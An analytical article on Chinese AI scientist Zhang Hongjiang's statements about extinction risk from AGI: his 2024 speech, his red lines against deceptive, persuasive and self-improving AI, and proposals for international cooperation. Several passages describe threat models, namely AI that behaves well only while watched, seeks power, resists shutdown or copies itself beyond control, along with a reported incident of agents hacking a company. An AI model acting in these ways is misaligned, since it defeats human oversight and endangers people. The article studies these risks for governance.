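# Zhang Hongjiang's public statements on catastrophic and existential risk from AGI

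## Who Zhang Hongjiang is and what he said in 2023

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) is a Chinese computer scientist, technology executive and investor. He was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one of China's leading AI research institutes. He is among the best-known people in Chinese AI to have said publicly that the technology could lead to human extinction, and he has made his main statements on the subject since 2023.

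In the debate Zhang joined, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, whereas a narrow system handles one task, such as translation. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. A catastrophic risk is a risk of global harm that humanity might survive. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if humanity never recovered. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

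For *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) searched Chinese sources for terms such as 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They found what they call an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars worried about existential risk. They looked only for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection shows that such views exist in China but not how common they are.

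### Career

Zhang made his name in multimedia computing, the analysis and search of images and video. According to Source Code Capital's profile *HongJiang Zhang*, he earned a bachelor's degree from Zhengzhou University and a doctorate in electrical engineering from the Technical University of Denmark, spent time at the National University of Singapore, and then became a research manager at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Palo Alto. The firm has an interest in praising him, but his record is substantial, with more than 400 papers, four books, and technical achievement awards in 2010 and 2012 from the two main professional societies in computing. In February 2022 the US National Academy of Engineering elected him an international member. It had about 310 such members at the time, according to Yicai Global's *US Engineering Academy Elects Two New Chinese Members*.

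Zhang joined Hewlett-Packard in 1995 and returned to China four years later to help build up Microsoft's business there. He was a founding member of Microsoft Research Asia, where many of China's AI researchers trained, and later chief technology officer of Microsoft's research and development group for the region. After Microsoft he became chief executive of Kingsoft, a Hong Kong-listed software company, and he retired from it on 1 December 2016. The dates of these moves come from *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (Bit Wise, 2024), a piece by an anonymous writer on Chinese AI policy for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Bit Wise also writes that Zhang "founded his own company" in the early 2010s, which probably refers to Kingsoft Cloud, the cloud-computing business he started inside Kingsoft.

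Since 2017 he has been a venture partner at Source Code Capital, a Beijing investment firm with stakes in TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the delivery company Meituan. Nanyang Technological University's profile *HongJiang Zhang* also lists him as an adviser to the Carlyle Group, an American private equity firm, and a board member of Ant Group. These roles give him a personal interest in how the industry fares.

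BAAI was founded in 2018. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three other Chinese researchers, describes it as a state-backed non-profit, which is more accurate than the Chinese newspaper Global Times's description of it as private. BAAI was one of the first organisations in China to build large language models, and in 2021 its WuDao model had more parameters (the values a model learns in training) than any other in the world.

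Zhang's exact title at the academy is unclear. The Singapore Conference on AI's profile *Hongjiang Zhang*, dated 4 December 2023, gives it as "Chairman" in the heading and "Chairman of Academic Advisory Committee" in the text. Wasil and Durgin still listed him as chairman in July 2024. The chairman is now Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who ran the academy day to day in 2023. "Founding chairman" is the safe description, and the organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, use it for him.

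### Contact with AI safety before 2023

Zhang knew the argument for AI risk well before ChatGPT made it a public subject. In 2021 he and Huang endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang also discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at one of China's main AI conferences.

*Human Compatible* argues that the usual way of building AI, giving a machine a fixed objective to optimise, becomes more dangerous as machines grow more capable, because nobody can specify human objectives completely and correctly. Russell proposes building machines that stay uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask, defer and accept being switched off.

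Zhang's endorsement and conversation on stage show that he knew this argument, but not that he agreed with it. There is more evidence for Huang, who published a paper with six co-authors in 2021 on technical countermeasures to the risks of AGI. The paper, one of the earliest substantial Chinese treatments of the subject, discusses how such systems might escape human control. Both men had therefore encountered the question before foreign reporters began asking BAAI's leaders about dangerous AI in 2023.

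### The two open letters

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 pressed people in the field to take a position. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, launched the first in late March, asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, notes that some Chinese professionals signed. Huang signed, but there is no confirmation that Zhang did.

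The second appeal, released at the end of May, was a single sentence. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* declares that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It proposes no policy, which made it easier for people who thought a pause unworkable to sign. Altman signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported more than 370 signatories at the launch. The three from China were Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Xianyuan Zhan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, is easy to confuse with Zhang Hongjiang, who was not on the list at launch. There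 is no confirmation that Zhang Hongjiang signed later.

Zhang's missing signature is weak evidence of what he believes, since many people who agree with an open letter never sign it. His position at a state-backed institute does not by itself explain why he didn't sign, because Huang held the more exposed post at the same institute and signed the more demanding of the two letters.

### The BAAI conference of June 2023

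BAAI's annual conference opened in Beijing on 9 June 2023, ten days after the extinction statement. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* reports that more than 200 scholars and practitioners attended and that the conference focused particularly on AI risks and ethics. A deputy minister of science and technology and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening, which suggests that officials were at least comfortable being seen there.

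Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke by video on the Saturday to open a forum on safety and alignment. According to Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), he predicted that AGI systems might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within a decade, and cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example of countries jointly managing a dangerous technology. The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023) reported that he called on China to play a key part in setting AI safety rules.

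Hinton closed the conference with a more pessimistic talk, which Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* covers at length. He said that superintelligent systems might arrive much sooner than he used to think and would become extremely good at deceiving people. He knew of no case, he said, in which less intelligent things control much more intelligent ones. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed. He told the audience that AI was "nowhere near" human-level intelligence, and that designers could keep future systems safe by giving them well-chosen goals.

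At the same event, the academy released WuDao 3.0, a family of open-source models. Huang presented them himself, about ten weeks after he signed the pause letter. The release did not breach the letter, since the largest of the new language models had 33 billion parameters and was less capable than GPT-4. It does show that the academy considered building models compatible with worrying about them.

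### The WIRED interview

Zhang spoke to WIRED around the time of the conference. He praised Altman's tour and pointed out that Chinese scientists, including BAAI's director, had signed the pause letter. He also said that BAAI had long focused on more immediate risks, and suggested that smarter models can make things safer.

The remark about immediate risks fits what is known of Chinese research at the time. In 2022 Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and a founder of the field in China, was warning about algorithmic bias and about deepfake fraud, which he considered already a danger. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for services like ChatGPT. The remark also fits BAAI's own output. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits Huang with a long interest in advanced AI but finds that the academy "has not been a major producer" of safety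 research. Zhang was therefore describing his institute's priorities accurately, and also admitting that BAAI mostly did not work on the risks featured at the conference.

His remark that smarter models can make things safer is the most contentious thing he said, and it could mean at least three things. One is that a more capable model makes fewer mistakes. It misreads fewer instructions, invents fewer facts and is better at recognizing what a user would object to. Altman had made a similar claim in Beijing, but he credited OpenAI's alignment work, not GPT-4's intelligence, for making the model's answers fit human values better.

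The second reading is that capable models can help people check other models. Researchers call this scalable oversight, and Altman recommended it in the same talk. If one AI system writes a program of a hundred thousand lines, no human reviewer can read it all carefully. A second system can search it for faults and pass the suspicious passages to a person, who then has to judge only a few dozen lines. A better second system finds more faults. The third reading is that strong models could help with defence more broadly, by finding security holes before attackers do or by doing part of the safety research themselves.

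Each reading has some merit, but many alignment researchers would still reject the general claim because it conflates what a system can do with what it is trying to do. A system may understand perfectly well what people want and pursue something else. If its objective is slightly wrong, extra intelligence helps it satisfy the wrong objective more thoroughly. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, made this case to the US Senate in 2023. In testimony that Wasil and Durgin quote, he said that a powerful system that finds a loophole in its goals could do severe harm that nobody foresaw, and that there may be only a few chances to get the alignment of superhuman AI right. LeCun and Russell also disagree on this point. LeCun's confidence depends on designers writing good goals into the machine, which Russell argues they cannot do completely.

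Hinton's point about deception makes the problem worse because developers judge whether a model is safe by watching how it behaves. A weak model's behavior will reveal its bad aims, but a strong model with bad aims might behave well for as long as it is watched. Oversight by AI has the same problem, since somebody has to establish that the supervising model is honest. A supervisor much weaker than the model it checks will miss things, and one that comes from the same training process may share the model's faults.

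Even where greater intelligence reduces the number of errors, the harm from each error can grow faster than the number falls. If a new model makes a tenth as many serious mistakes as the old one, but people trust it enough to let it run systems where each mistake does a hundred times more harm, the expected harm (the chance of a failure multiplied by the harm it does) rises tenfold.

Zhang Bo had raised the objection within China, arguing that intelligence and control conflict because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, and so cannot obey people completely. On the evidence of 2023, Zhang Hongjiang's claim holds up best for the immediate risks he said BAAI had worked on, where failures come mostly from models that are not good enough. It is much weaker for the risk named in the extinction statement, where the danger comes from a system that is very good at pursuing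 the wrong goal.

It is difficult to say how seriously he himself took that second risk in June 2023. In the interview he described the concerns of Altman, whose tour he admired, and of the colleagues who had signed a letter, rather than his own. He did not explain how AGI could kill people or estimate the probability, and his one substantive claim about safety was reassuring. He was also talking to a foreign magazine, where mentioning Chinese signatories counters the common suspicion that nobody in China cares about the subject. By the following spring he was telling an audience in Beijing, in the translation that Bit Wise published, that AI "may also lead to human extinction".

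## The March 2024 speech on how AI could threaten human survival

Zhang explained that fear at greater length on 24 March 2024 in a keynote at the China Development Forum, an annual conference in Beijing that brings Chinese officials together with foreign business leaders. The Development Research Center of the State Council, a think tank attached to China's cabinet, hosts the forum, and one of the center's deputy directors chaired Zhang's session. He was therefore discussing human extinction at a government event as well as among scientists who already worried about it.

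The source for the speech is a Chinese summary of about three pages, which Liu Changjie (刘长杰, 2024) wrote for the organisers in *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* ("Seminar on the development and governance of AI"). Liu attributes some sentences to Zhang and leaves others unattributed. The ideas are Zhang's, but the wording, order and omissions may be Liu's.

### The steps of the argument

Zhang began by saying that multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text, would give robots a brain and turn today's "information systems" into "action systems". He described a robot that chose the dinosaur when told to pick the extinct animal out of a pile of toys, and a robot that picked up a bottle of water when someone told it they were thirsty. Earlier robots could fetch a named object but not act on an abstract idea.

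He credited this progress largely to scale. A scaling law is the observed pattern that models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters. In Liu's account, a language model with a few billion "data" handles only some language tasks, while one with more than 500 billion solves practically all of them. (Liu does not specify the unit.) Zhang also proposed a "new Moore's law", named after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. Under his version, a new generation of models arrives every one to two years, the cost of training falls to a quarter every 18 months, and the cost of running a model falls to a tenth every four months. That last rate can only hold briefly, since it would cut the cost a thousandfold in one year and a billionfold in three.

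Zhang took from Hinton the idea that digital systems learn from one another and pass on what they have accumulated to the next system, and he concluded that AGI will soon surpass people in every respect. He said that human learning has followed a gently sloping straight line while machine learning follows an exponential curve, so people can no longer keep up once the two cross. In earlier waves of automation, displaced workers could move into new kinds of work, but Zhang argued that this time new machines would fill those jobs too.

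Zhang said a system able to improve itself would be even more frightening than mass unemployment. He called for immediate, decisive action, including red lines and closer international cooperation.

On a panel in Beijing around the same time, he made a less sweeping claim about jobs. In Bit Wise's translation, he said that workers of average skill might lose their jobs but that those at the top need not worry. He also gave an example that supports the stronger claim. After losing to the computer Deep Blue, the chess champion Garry Kasparov expected machines to become a great help to human players. Zhang pointed out that chess programs no longer need human help.

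### Extinction and self-improvement in the Chinese text

Liu mentions extinction twice. Where Zhang turns from benefits to risks, Liu writes that the development of AGI will create risks that "may even lead to human extinction" (甚至可能导致人类灭绝). Near the end, in a passage Liu attributes directly to Zhang, Zhang warns of "global catastrophic consequences" that may amount to a danger of human extinction (人类灭绝性的危险). An English version that kept only "catastrophic" would omit the claim about extinction. Both sentences use 可能 ("may"), and neither gives a probability or a date.

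Liu's phrase for self-improvement, 重新自我改善 (literally "improve itself anew"), is vaguer. The usual Chinese term for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds better successors in repeated rounds, is 递归自我改进. "Anew" could mean repeated rounds or a single redesign, so an English translation that used "recursive" would be more definite than the Chinese.

Liu also describes the consequence more mildly, saying that self-improvement would bring humanity "some deep-level risks" (一些深层次风险), but never writes that it would cause extinction. Readers could reasonably infer that link, because extinction comes up both before and after this passage and Zhang called self-improvement the most frightening prospect.

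### The crossing curves

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate Zhang's two lines. If human skill after t steps is 100 + t and machine skill is 2^t, people start at 100 and gain one point per step, while the machine starts at 1 and doubles each step.

| Step | Human skill | Machine skill | Machine starting ten times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 106 | 64 | 6.4 |
| 7 | 107 | 128 | 12.8 |
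| 10 | 110 | 1,024 | 102.4 |
| 11 | 111 | 2,048 | 204.8 |

The machine first takes the lead at step 7, by 128 to 107. If it starts ten times lower, it leads from step 11, and if it starts a million times lower, it leads from step 27. Each doubling makes up a factor of two, so starting k times lower delays the lead by only about log₂ k steps, a little over three when k is ten and about twenty when k is a million.

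This part of Zhang's argument is good. If machines are improving exponentially, their poor performance today doesn't refute him, because they would soon close even a huge gap. The example also shows why the change might look sudden. The machine has 60% of human skill one step before it overtakes humans, and more than nine times human skill three steps after.

But the example assumes exponential growth and cannot show that the growth will last. If the machine doubles until step 6 and then stalls at 64, its record up to that point matches the table, yet the lines never cross. Many technologies have followed this kind of S-shaped curve, and it is hard to tell from the early part when the curve will flatten. The human line is also doubtful. One person's ability to learn may rise slowly, but humanity's knowledge has grown much faster than a straight line because people write things down and teach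 each other.

Putting people and machines on one scale is another simplification. Each task may have its own pair of curves, so machines might overtake people in mathematics decades before they do in plumbing. Zhang's conclusion about jobs holds only if machines overtake people at nearly every task, whereas his worry about self-improvement could be justified if they did so in AI research alone.

The formulas also leave out what the machine does with its skill. A machine at 1,000 might cure diseases or attack power grids, and the curves would be the same.

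### Scaling and the dispute with LeCun

Whether the machine curve keeps rising depends heavily on scaling, which Zhang defended at the Beijing panel. The other panellists were Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University policy scholar who advises the government, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. Bit Wise's translation is machine-assisted, so the English wording may not be exact.

The moderator raised LeCun's view that training on large amounts of text cannot by itself produce human-level intelligence. Zhang replied that people who expect the approach to hit its limits soon are "not real practitioners", and that anyone doing the work would believe in the scaling law. This is a poor argument, because LeCun's employer, Meta, was training large language models, and practitioners have a professional and financial interest in believing that scaling works.

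In his second, better reply, Zhang said that he respected LeCun, who thinks data-driven systems cannot truly reason and so cannot reach AGI, but that their disagreement was a matter of definition: "By my definition, we're moving in that direction." He conceded that data might be running short.

A scaling law does not by itself give an exponential curve over time. Researchers commonly write it as L = a·C^(−b), where L is the model's prediction error, C is the computing power used in training, and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power cuts the error by about 11%, and cutting it by another 11% takes another tenfold increase. Steady progress therefore requires computing power to keep multiplying, unless better methods achieve more with the same amount.

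When someone in the audience asked about Altman's reported plan to spend $7 trillion on semiconductors, Zhang called the figure a reasonable prediction and said that scaling current models up a thousand times might require that much.

Li agreed with Zhang that scaling had not reached its limits, but he doubted that AI would match human imagination within ten or twenty years. He also took seriously LeCun's complaint that large models lack a world model. Xue warned that the field might have to return to a path it had abandoned, as carmakers returned to electric vehicles after a century.

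LeCun had made his own case earlier that month on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said that intelligent behaviour requires an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models had none of these abilities or only primitive versions of them.

LeCun supported this with a calculation. A large model trains on about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries roughly 20 megabytes per second, so the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes, some fifty times as much as the model. LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by watching and acting, not from language. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a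 byte of text may hold more knowledge than a byte of vision. The objection is fair because much of what reaches the eye is repetitive, so the byte count alone cannot show where people get most of their knowledge.

LeCun used "world model" to mean a system that takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. Zhang thought Sora, OpenAI's video generator, was already showing some understanding of this kind. The cars in its videos kept to the road and turned naturally, although nobody had programmed it with the rules of driving. When the moderator suggested that this was only imitation, Zhang cited the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he could not understand what he could not create. Zhang inferred that creating something shows that one understands it, but Feynman's remark implies only that one must be able to create something to understand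 it.

LeCun's objection also covered video. He said Meta's researchers had tried for about ten years to teach systems about the world by having them predict video, and had failed because no model can predict every detail of a scene, down to the texture of a carpet.

Events since then have gone against LeCun on reasoning, while his point about the physical world has held up better. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the community around the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof. It was the latest in a run of results that De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, trace back to May, when AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Marcus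 (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, rightly points out that Alpöge guided the work over months, and denies that AGI has arrived. But Alpöge's guidance lends little support to the claim that language models cannot reason.

LeCun now makes an exception for coding and mathematics. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that language models excel at both (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He added that robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). Zhang was right in 2024 that the approach was far from its limits, although developers have since relied on new training methods as well as size. Progress has been uneven, which fits many separate curves better than the single pair he drew.

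### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that self-improvement would be a turning point goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Vernor Vinge quotes the central passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

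Zhang's curve is exponential even before machines improve themselves, because people build larger models and the models share what they learn. In Good's argument, rapid growth starts only once machines design other machines. The two accounts are compatible, because Good's explosion would begin at about the point where Zhang's lines cross in AI research.

Whether it would begin depends on how much each round of improvement adds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, treats this as a question of how fast a system's intelligence grows when the system uses it to improve itself. He notes that many people have disputed Good's conclusion. Good's premise, that a clever machine can design a cleverer one, is consistent with both gains that level off and gains that keep growing. Suppose, again for illustration, that the first redesign adds 10 points of skill.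 If every later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20 points, but if each adds one and a half times as much, the first ten redesigns add more than 1,100.

LeCun argues that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity, according to Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a Korean report on the Seoul event. Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the Riemann proof. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that its methods should make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes building better AI. Zhang did not argue for either forecast. Liu's sentence about self-improvement is conditional and doesn't estimate how fast it would happen.

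### Hinton on digital and biological computation

Zhang credited Hinton with concluding that digital computation has already exceeded biological computation in "efficiency" (效率). Hinton says the opposite about energy efficiency. The abstract of his May 2023 Cambridge lecture, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), describes digital computers as needing a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. Analogue hardware, which works more like a brain, could run on very little power.

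The word does fit the way digital systems share knowledge. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract of a November 2023 lecture, describes thousands of identical copies of a model that each study different data and then average the changes to their weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned. Every copy gains from what all the others studied. People and analogue machines can't do this, so a student has to imitate a teacher, which Hinton calls "a slow and painful process".

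This method works between identical copies of a model. A new model with a different design cannot simply average its weights with those of an older one, so Zhang's remark that systems pass their knowledge on to the next system goes somewhat beyond Hinton's mechanism. In Liu's account, Zhang is also more certain than Hinton, saying that digital computation will soon overtake people in every respect. Hinton wrote that it is "probably" far better at acquiring knowledge and "may soon" be much more intelligent than people.

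### From capability to harm

A machine could be far more capable than people and still do them no harm. Hinton wrote that people probably could not stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control, and that the most urgent research question is therefore how to ensure that it never wants to.

Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom explain why AI might threaten human survival. Russell points to the misspecified goals he warned of in *Human Compatible*. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so greater intelligence does not make a system kinder. He also argued that most goals give a system reason to seek power, since it is usually more likely to achieve its goal if it has more resources and nobody switches it off or changes that goal.

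Russell illustrates the second claim with a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. This would be a nuisance in a weak robot, but people might be unable to correct a system that has passed Zhang's crossing point.

LeCun rejects the conclusion. He told Fortune that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames badly built sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers run AI agents, for incidents such as the July 2026 hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said the agents "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Russell could agree with that, since he fears machines that do what people asked in ways nobody wanted. The two disagree about whether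 better engineering can contain such machines as they grow more capable.

In Liu's account, Zhang does not explain why AI would cause harm. The robots and "action systems" he describes would give AI the means to do harm, and self-improvement could put it beyond human control. But he does not mention a badly specified goal, a drive for power or a person misusing the system. His call for red lines implies only that AI might do things its makers forbid.

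Liu may have cut an explanation of how AI could cause human extinction. Zhang certainly knew of one, since he had discussed *Human Compatible* with Russell years earlier, and in March 2024 he attended a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists drafted a joint statement on red lines. But Liu's editing is unlikely to be the only reason the explanation is missing. At the panel, for which a full translation exists, Zhang again cited extinction as a reason to spend more on safety and again did not say how it would happen.

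## His 2024 proposals on red lines, safety spending and cooperation

In March 2024 Zhang called for red lines, meaning capabilities that no AI system should have or actions that none should take. Three months later he named four in the Financial Times interview *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024). One, quoted in the headline, is that "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans". The others are that AI should not be more persuasive than people, produce weapons of mass destruction or improve itself recursively without human control.

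### The four lines and the Beijing statement

Zhang had already signed a longer list of red lines. On 10 and 11 March 2024, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) held their second meeting, in Beijing, with BAAI as a partner. Zhang was one of 24 scientists, policy experts and executives who signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains five red lines. He accepted the text by signing it, but he may not have helped write it.

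| Danger | Zhang, June 2024 | Beijing statement, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | AI should never be able to deceive humans | No consistently misleading designers or regulators about whether a system might cross another line |
| Self-improvement | None that is recursive and uncontrolled | No copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No producing them | No substantially increasing anyone's ability to design them |
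| Persuasion | No persuasive power beyond that of humans | No separate line |
| Power-seeking | No separate line | No unduly increasing its own power and influence |
| Cyberattacks | No separate line | No autonomous attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm |

A system that hides an ability during tests could cross any of the other red lines after release. The Beijing line on deception covers only this danger. Zhang's sentence is much wider. Read literally, it rules out any system able to deceive, even if it never does, including one that can bluff at poker or write dialogue for a convincing liar. He was probably stating an aim rather than drafting a rule. Regulators could enforce the Beijing wording more easily, but "consistently" leaves a gap because a system might need to mislead its testers only once.

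The two lists are nearly the same on self-improvement. The Beijing red line also covers systems that copy themselves, because switching off one computer will not stop a system that has put copies of itself on thousands. *Zhang Hongjiang* (2024), a summary of the interview by the financial data company Eulerpool, includes copying among Zhang's own worries.

Both lists allow people to use AI to build better AI as long as people stay in charge, but it is hard to say when they no longer are. For example, if an AI system proposes 10,000 changes to its successor in a day, one engineer could formally approve them all in eight hours while spending less than three seconds on each.

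The red line on weapons concerns people who would misuse AI, a danger missing from Liu's account of the March speech. A chatbot might explain a step that a terrorist group keeps getting wrong, even though it cannot build a weapon itself. The Beijing wording covers this kind of help, so it fits the case better than a ban on "producing" weapons. To apply it, testers have to compare what novices can do with the model against what they can do with textbooks and a search engine.

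The results of such tests have since become less reassuring. According to techUK's *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Three major AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

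The persuasion line has no direct equivalent in the Beijing list. A system that could talk people into almost anything could get into computers without breaking in, by persuading someone to give it access. A government or a fraudster could also use it to manipulate the public. But "beyond that of humans" is a vague limit, since it could refer to an average person or to the best salesperson alive. The limit also ignores scale, because a system only as persuasive as an ordinary salesperson would stay within it even while talking to ten million people at once.

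Zhang may have left out power-seeking and cyberattacks only because he was giving examples. Cyberattacks have since become the dialogues' most urgent subject. In 2026, signatories of a declaration in London warned that non-state groups with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports.

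### Enforcement and international cooperation

Zhang did not explain how governments should enforce his red lines, but three joint statements he signed do. The first came from a meeting near Oxford in October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) contains its text, which recommends immediately shutting down any system that crosses a red line, along with all its copies. Developers of the most advanced models would have to convince regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross a red line.

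In Beijing the signatories also proposed a way to put pressure on governments. Each country would register large models and training runs and adopt common safety requirements. International auditors would check the national rules, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. This would give governments a commercial reason to regulate, but it would do less to restrain companies that sell mostly at home and would not restrain a secret military project.

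The Venice statement of September 2024, reproduced in Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposes early-warning thresholds. A model below them would need only limited testing. For a model above them, governments could require that independent experts approve a "safety case" before training continued or the model was deployed. A safety case is a structured argument that the model's design makes harm unlikely.

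Zhang's own case for cooperation is less detailed. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, he told the China Development Forum that keeping AI behind red lines requires more cooperation between governments and the international scientific community. In the Financial Times interview, as Eulerpool summarises it, he stressed cooperation between China and the United States and praised Britain for hosting the first government summit on AI safety in 2023. Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had represented China at that summit, also spoke at the forum but apparently did not mention the summit's declaration. The newsletter suggests that this may reflect China's general preference for UN-led bodies.

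The need for cooperation follows from the dangers on his list. A country that bans self-copying systems is still exposed to one that escapes from a laboratory abroad. Its companies may also fall behind foreign competitors that ignore the ban, which gives every government a reason to wait for the others. As an investor, Zhang also has a commercial interest in cooperation, though that does not make the argument wrong. Better relations might ease American controls on chip exports, and in the same interview he discussed how those controls could affect China's AI in the long run.

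Checking that other countries comply is a harder problem. Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957 and influenced several nuclear treaties. But instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, whereas a training run looks from outside like any other work in a data centre. The signatories in Venice therefore asked for research on verification, including audits and mechanisms built into AI chips. The statements also don't bind the people who sign them. AI Safety in China notes that ByteDance's head of research and the head of the Chinese AI company Zhipu signed in Beijing without committing their companies to any concrete safety measure.

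Zhang did not call for a pause in his speech, on the panel or, as far as the summary shows, in the interview. The joint statements would allow regulators to stop a system that failed its tests while other developers carried on, whereas the 2023 pause letter applied to every laboratory regardless of test results. Zhang's position is therefore compatible with the rapid scaling he defended in March.

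### The nuclear comparison

On the Beijing panel in March 2024, according to the translation that Bit Wise published, Zhang said he had once heard at a closed-door AI meeting that 95% of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes to safety. The figure surprised him, but he believed it. If nuclear power spends that much on safety, he asked, shouldn't AI spend 10% or 15%, since it too might lead to human extinction? AI Safety in China reports this as a call for "at least" 10% or 15%, which is slightly firmer than the translation.

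He did not give a source for the figure, and no published source is known. The figure would be hard to check anyway, because safety and performance overlap in a reactor. For example, the metal tubes around the fuel contain radioactive material and also keep the reactor running, so research on them could count as spending on either.

Zhang's conclusion hardly depends on the 95% figure. If the true share were 50% or even 30%, nuclear engineers would still devote far more of their research to safety than he was asking of AI. The exact figure would matter only if he wanted AI to match it. At 95%, an industry spends $19 on safety research for every $1 on other research, compared with $1 for every $9 at 10%.

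The comparison therefore supports a much higher share than he proposed, especially since even the worst reactor accident would not wipe out humanity. Zhang did not explain how he got from 95% to 10% or 15%. He may have chosen figures he thought companies would accept.

The nuclear and AI industries differ in two important ways. First, engineers know the main ways a reactor fails, such as losing its coolant and overheating, and can calculate how much protection a second pump adds. Nobody can do a similar calculation for an AI system that might pursue the wrong goal. This is a reason to do more research, but it also means that a given sum buys less certain protection. Second, a nuclear plant cannot operate without a licence. Companies spend heavily on safety because regulators would otherwise keep the plant shut, not to meet a quota.

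A company could also meet a quota just by defining safety broadly. Suppose it spends $1 billion on AI research, including $30 million on alignment, $40 million on filters that block harmful requests and $50 million on making the model more reliable. Its safety share is 3% if only alignment counts and 12% if all three do, so under the broader definition it would meet a 10% target without changing its spending.

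A Chinese grant programme from the same month shows that the definition matters in practice. AI Safety in China describes a call by the National Natural Science Foundation of China for 31 projects on AI methods, worth 38 million yuan (about $5 million) in total. Its section on AI safety and security mostly covered attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model's training data, rather than alignment. Ten per cent of the programme would be 3.8 million yuan, not much more than one of its six larger grants.

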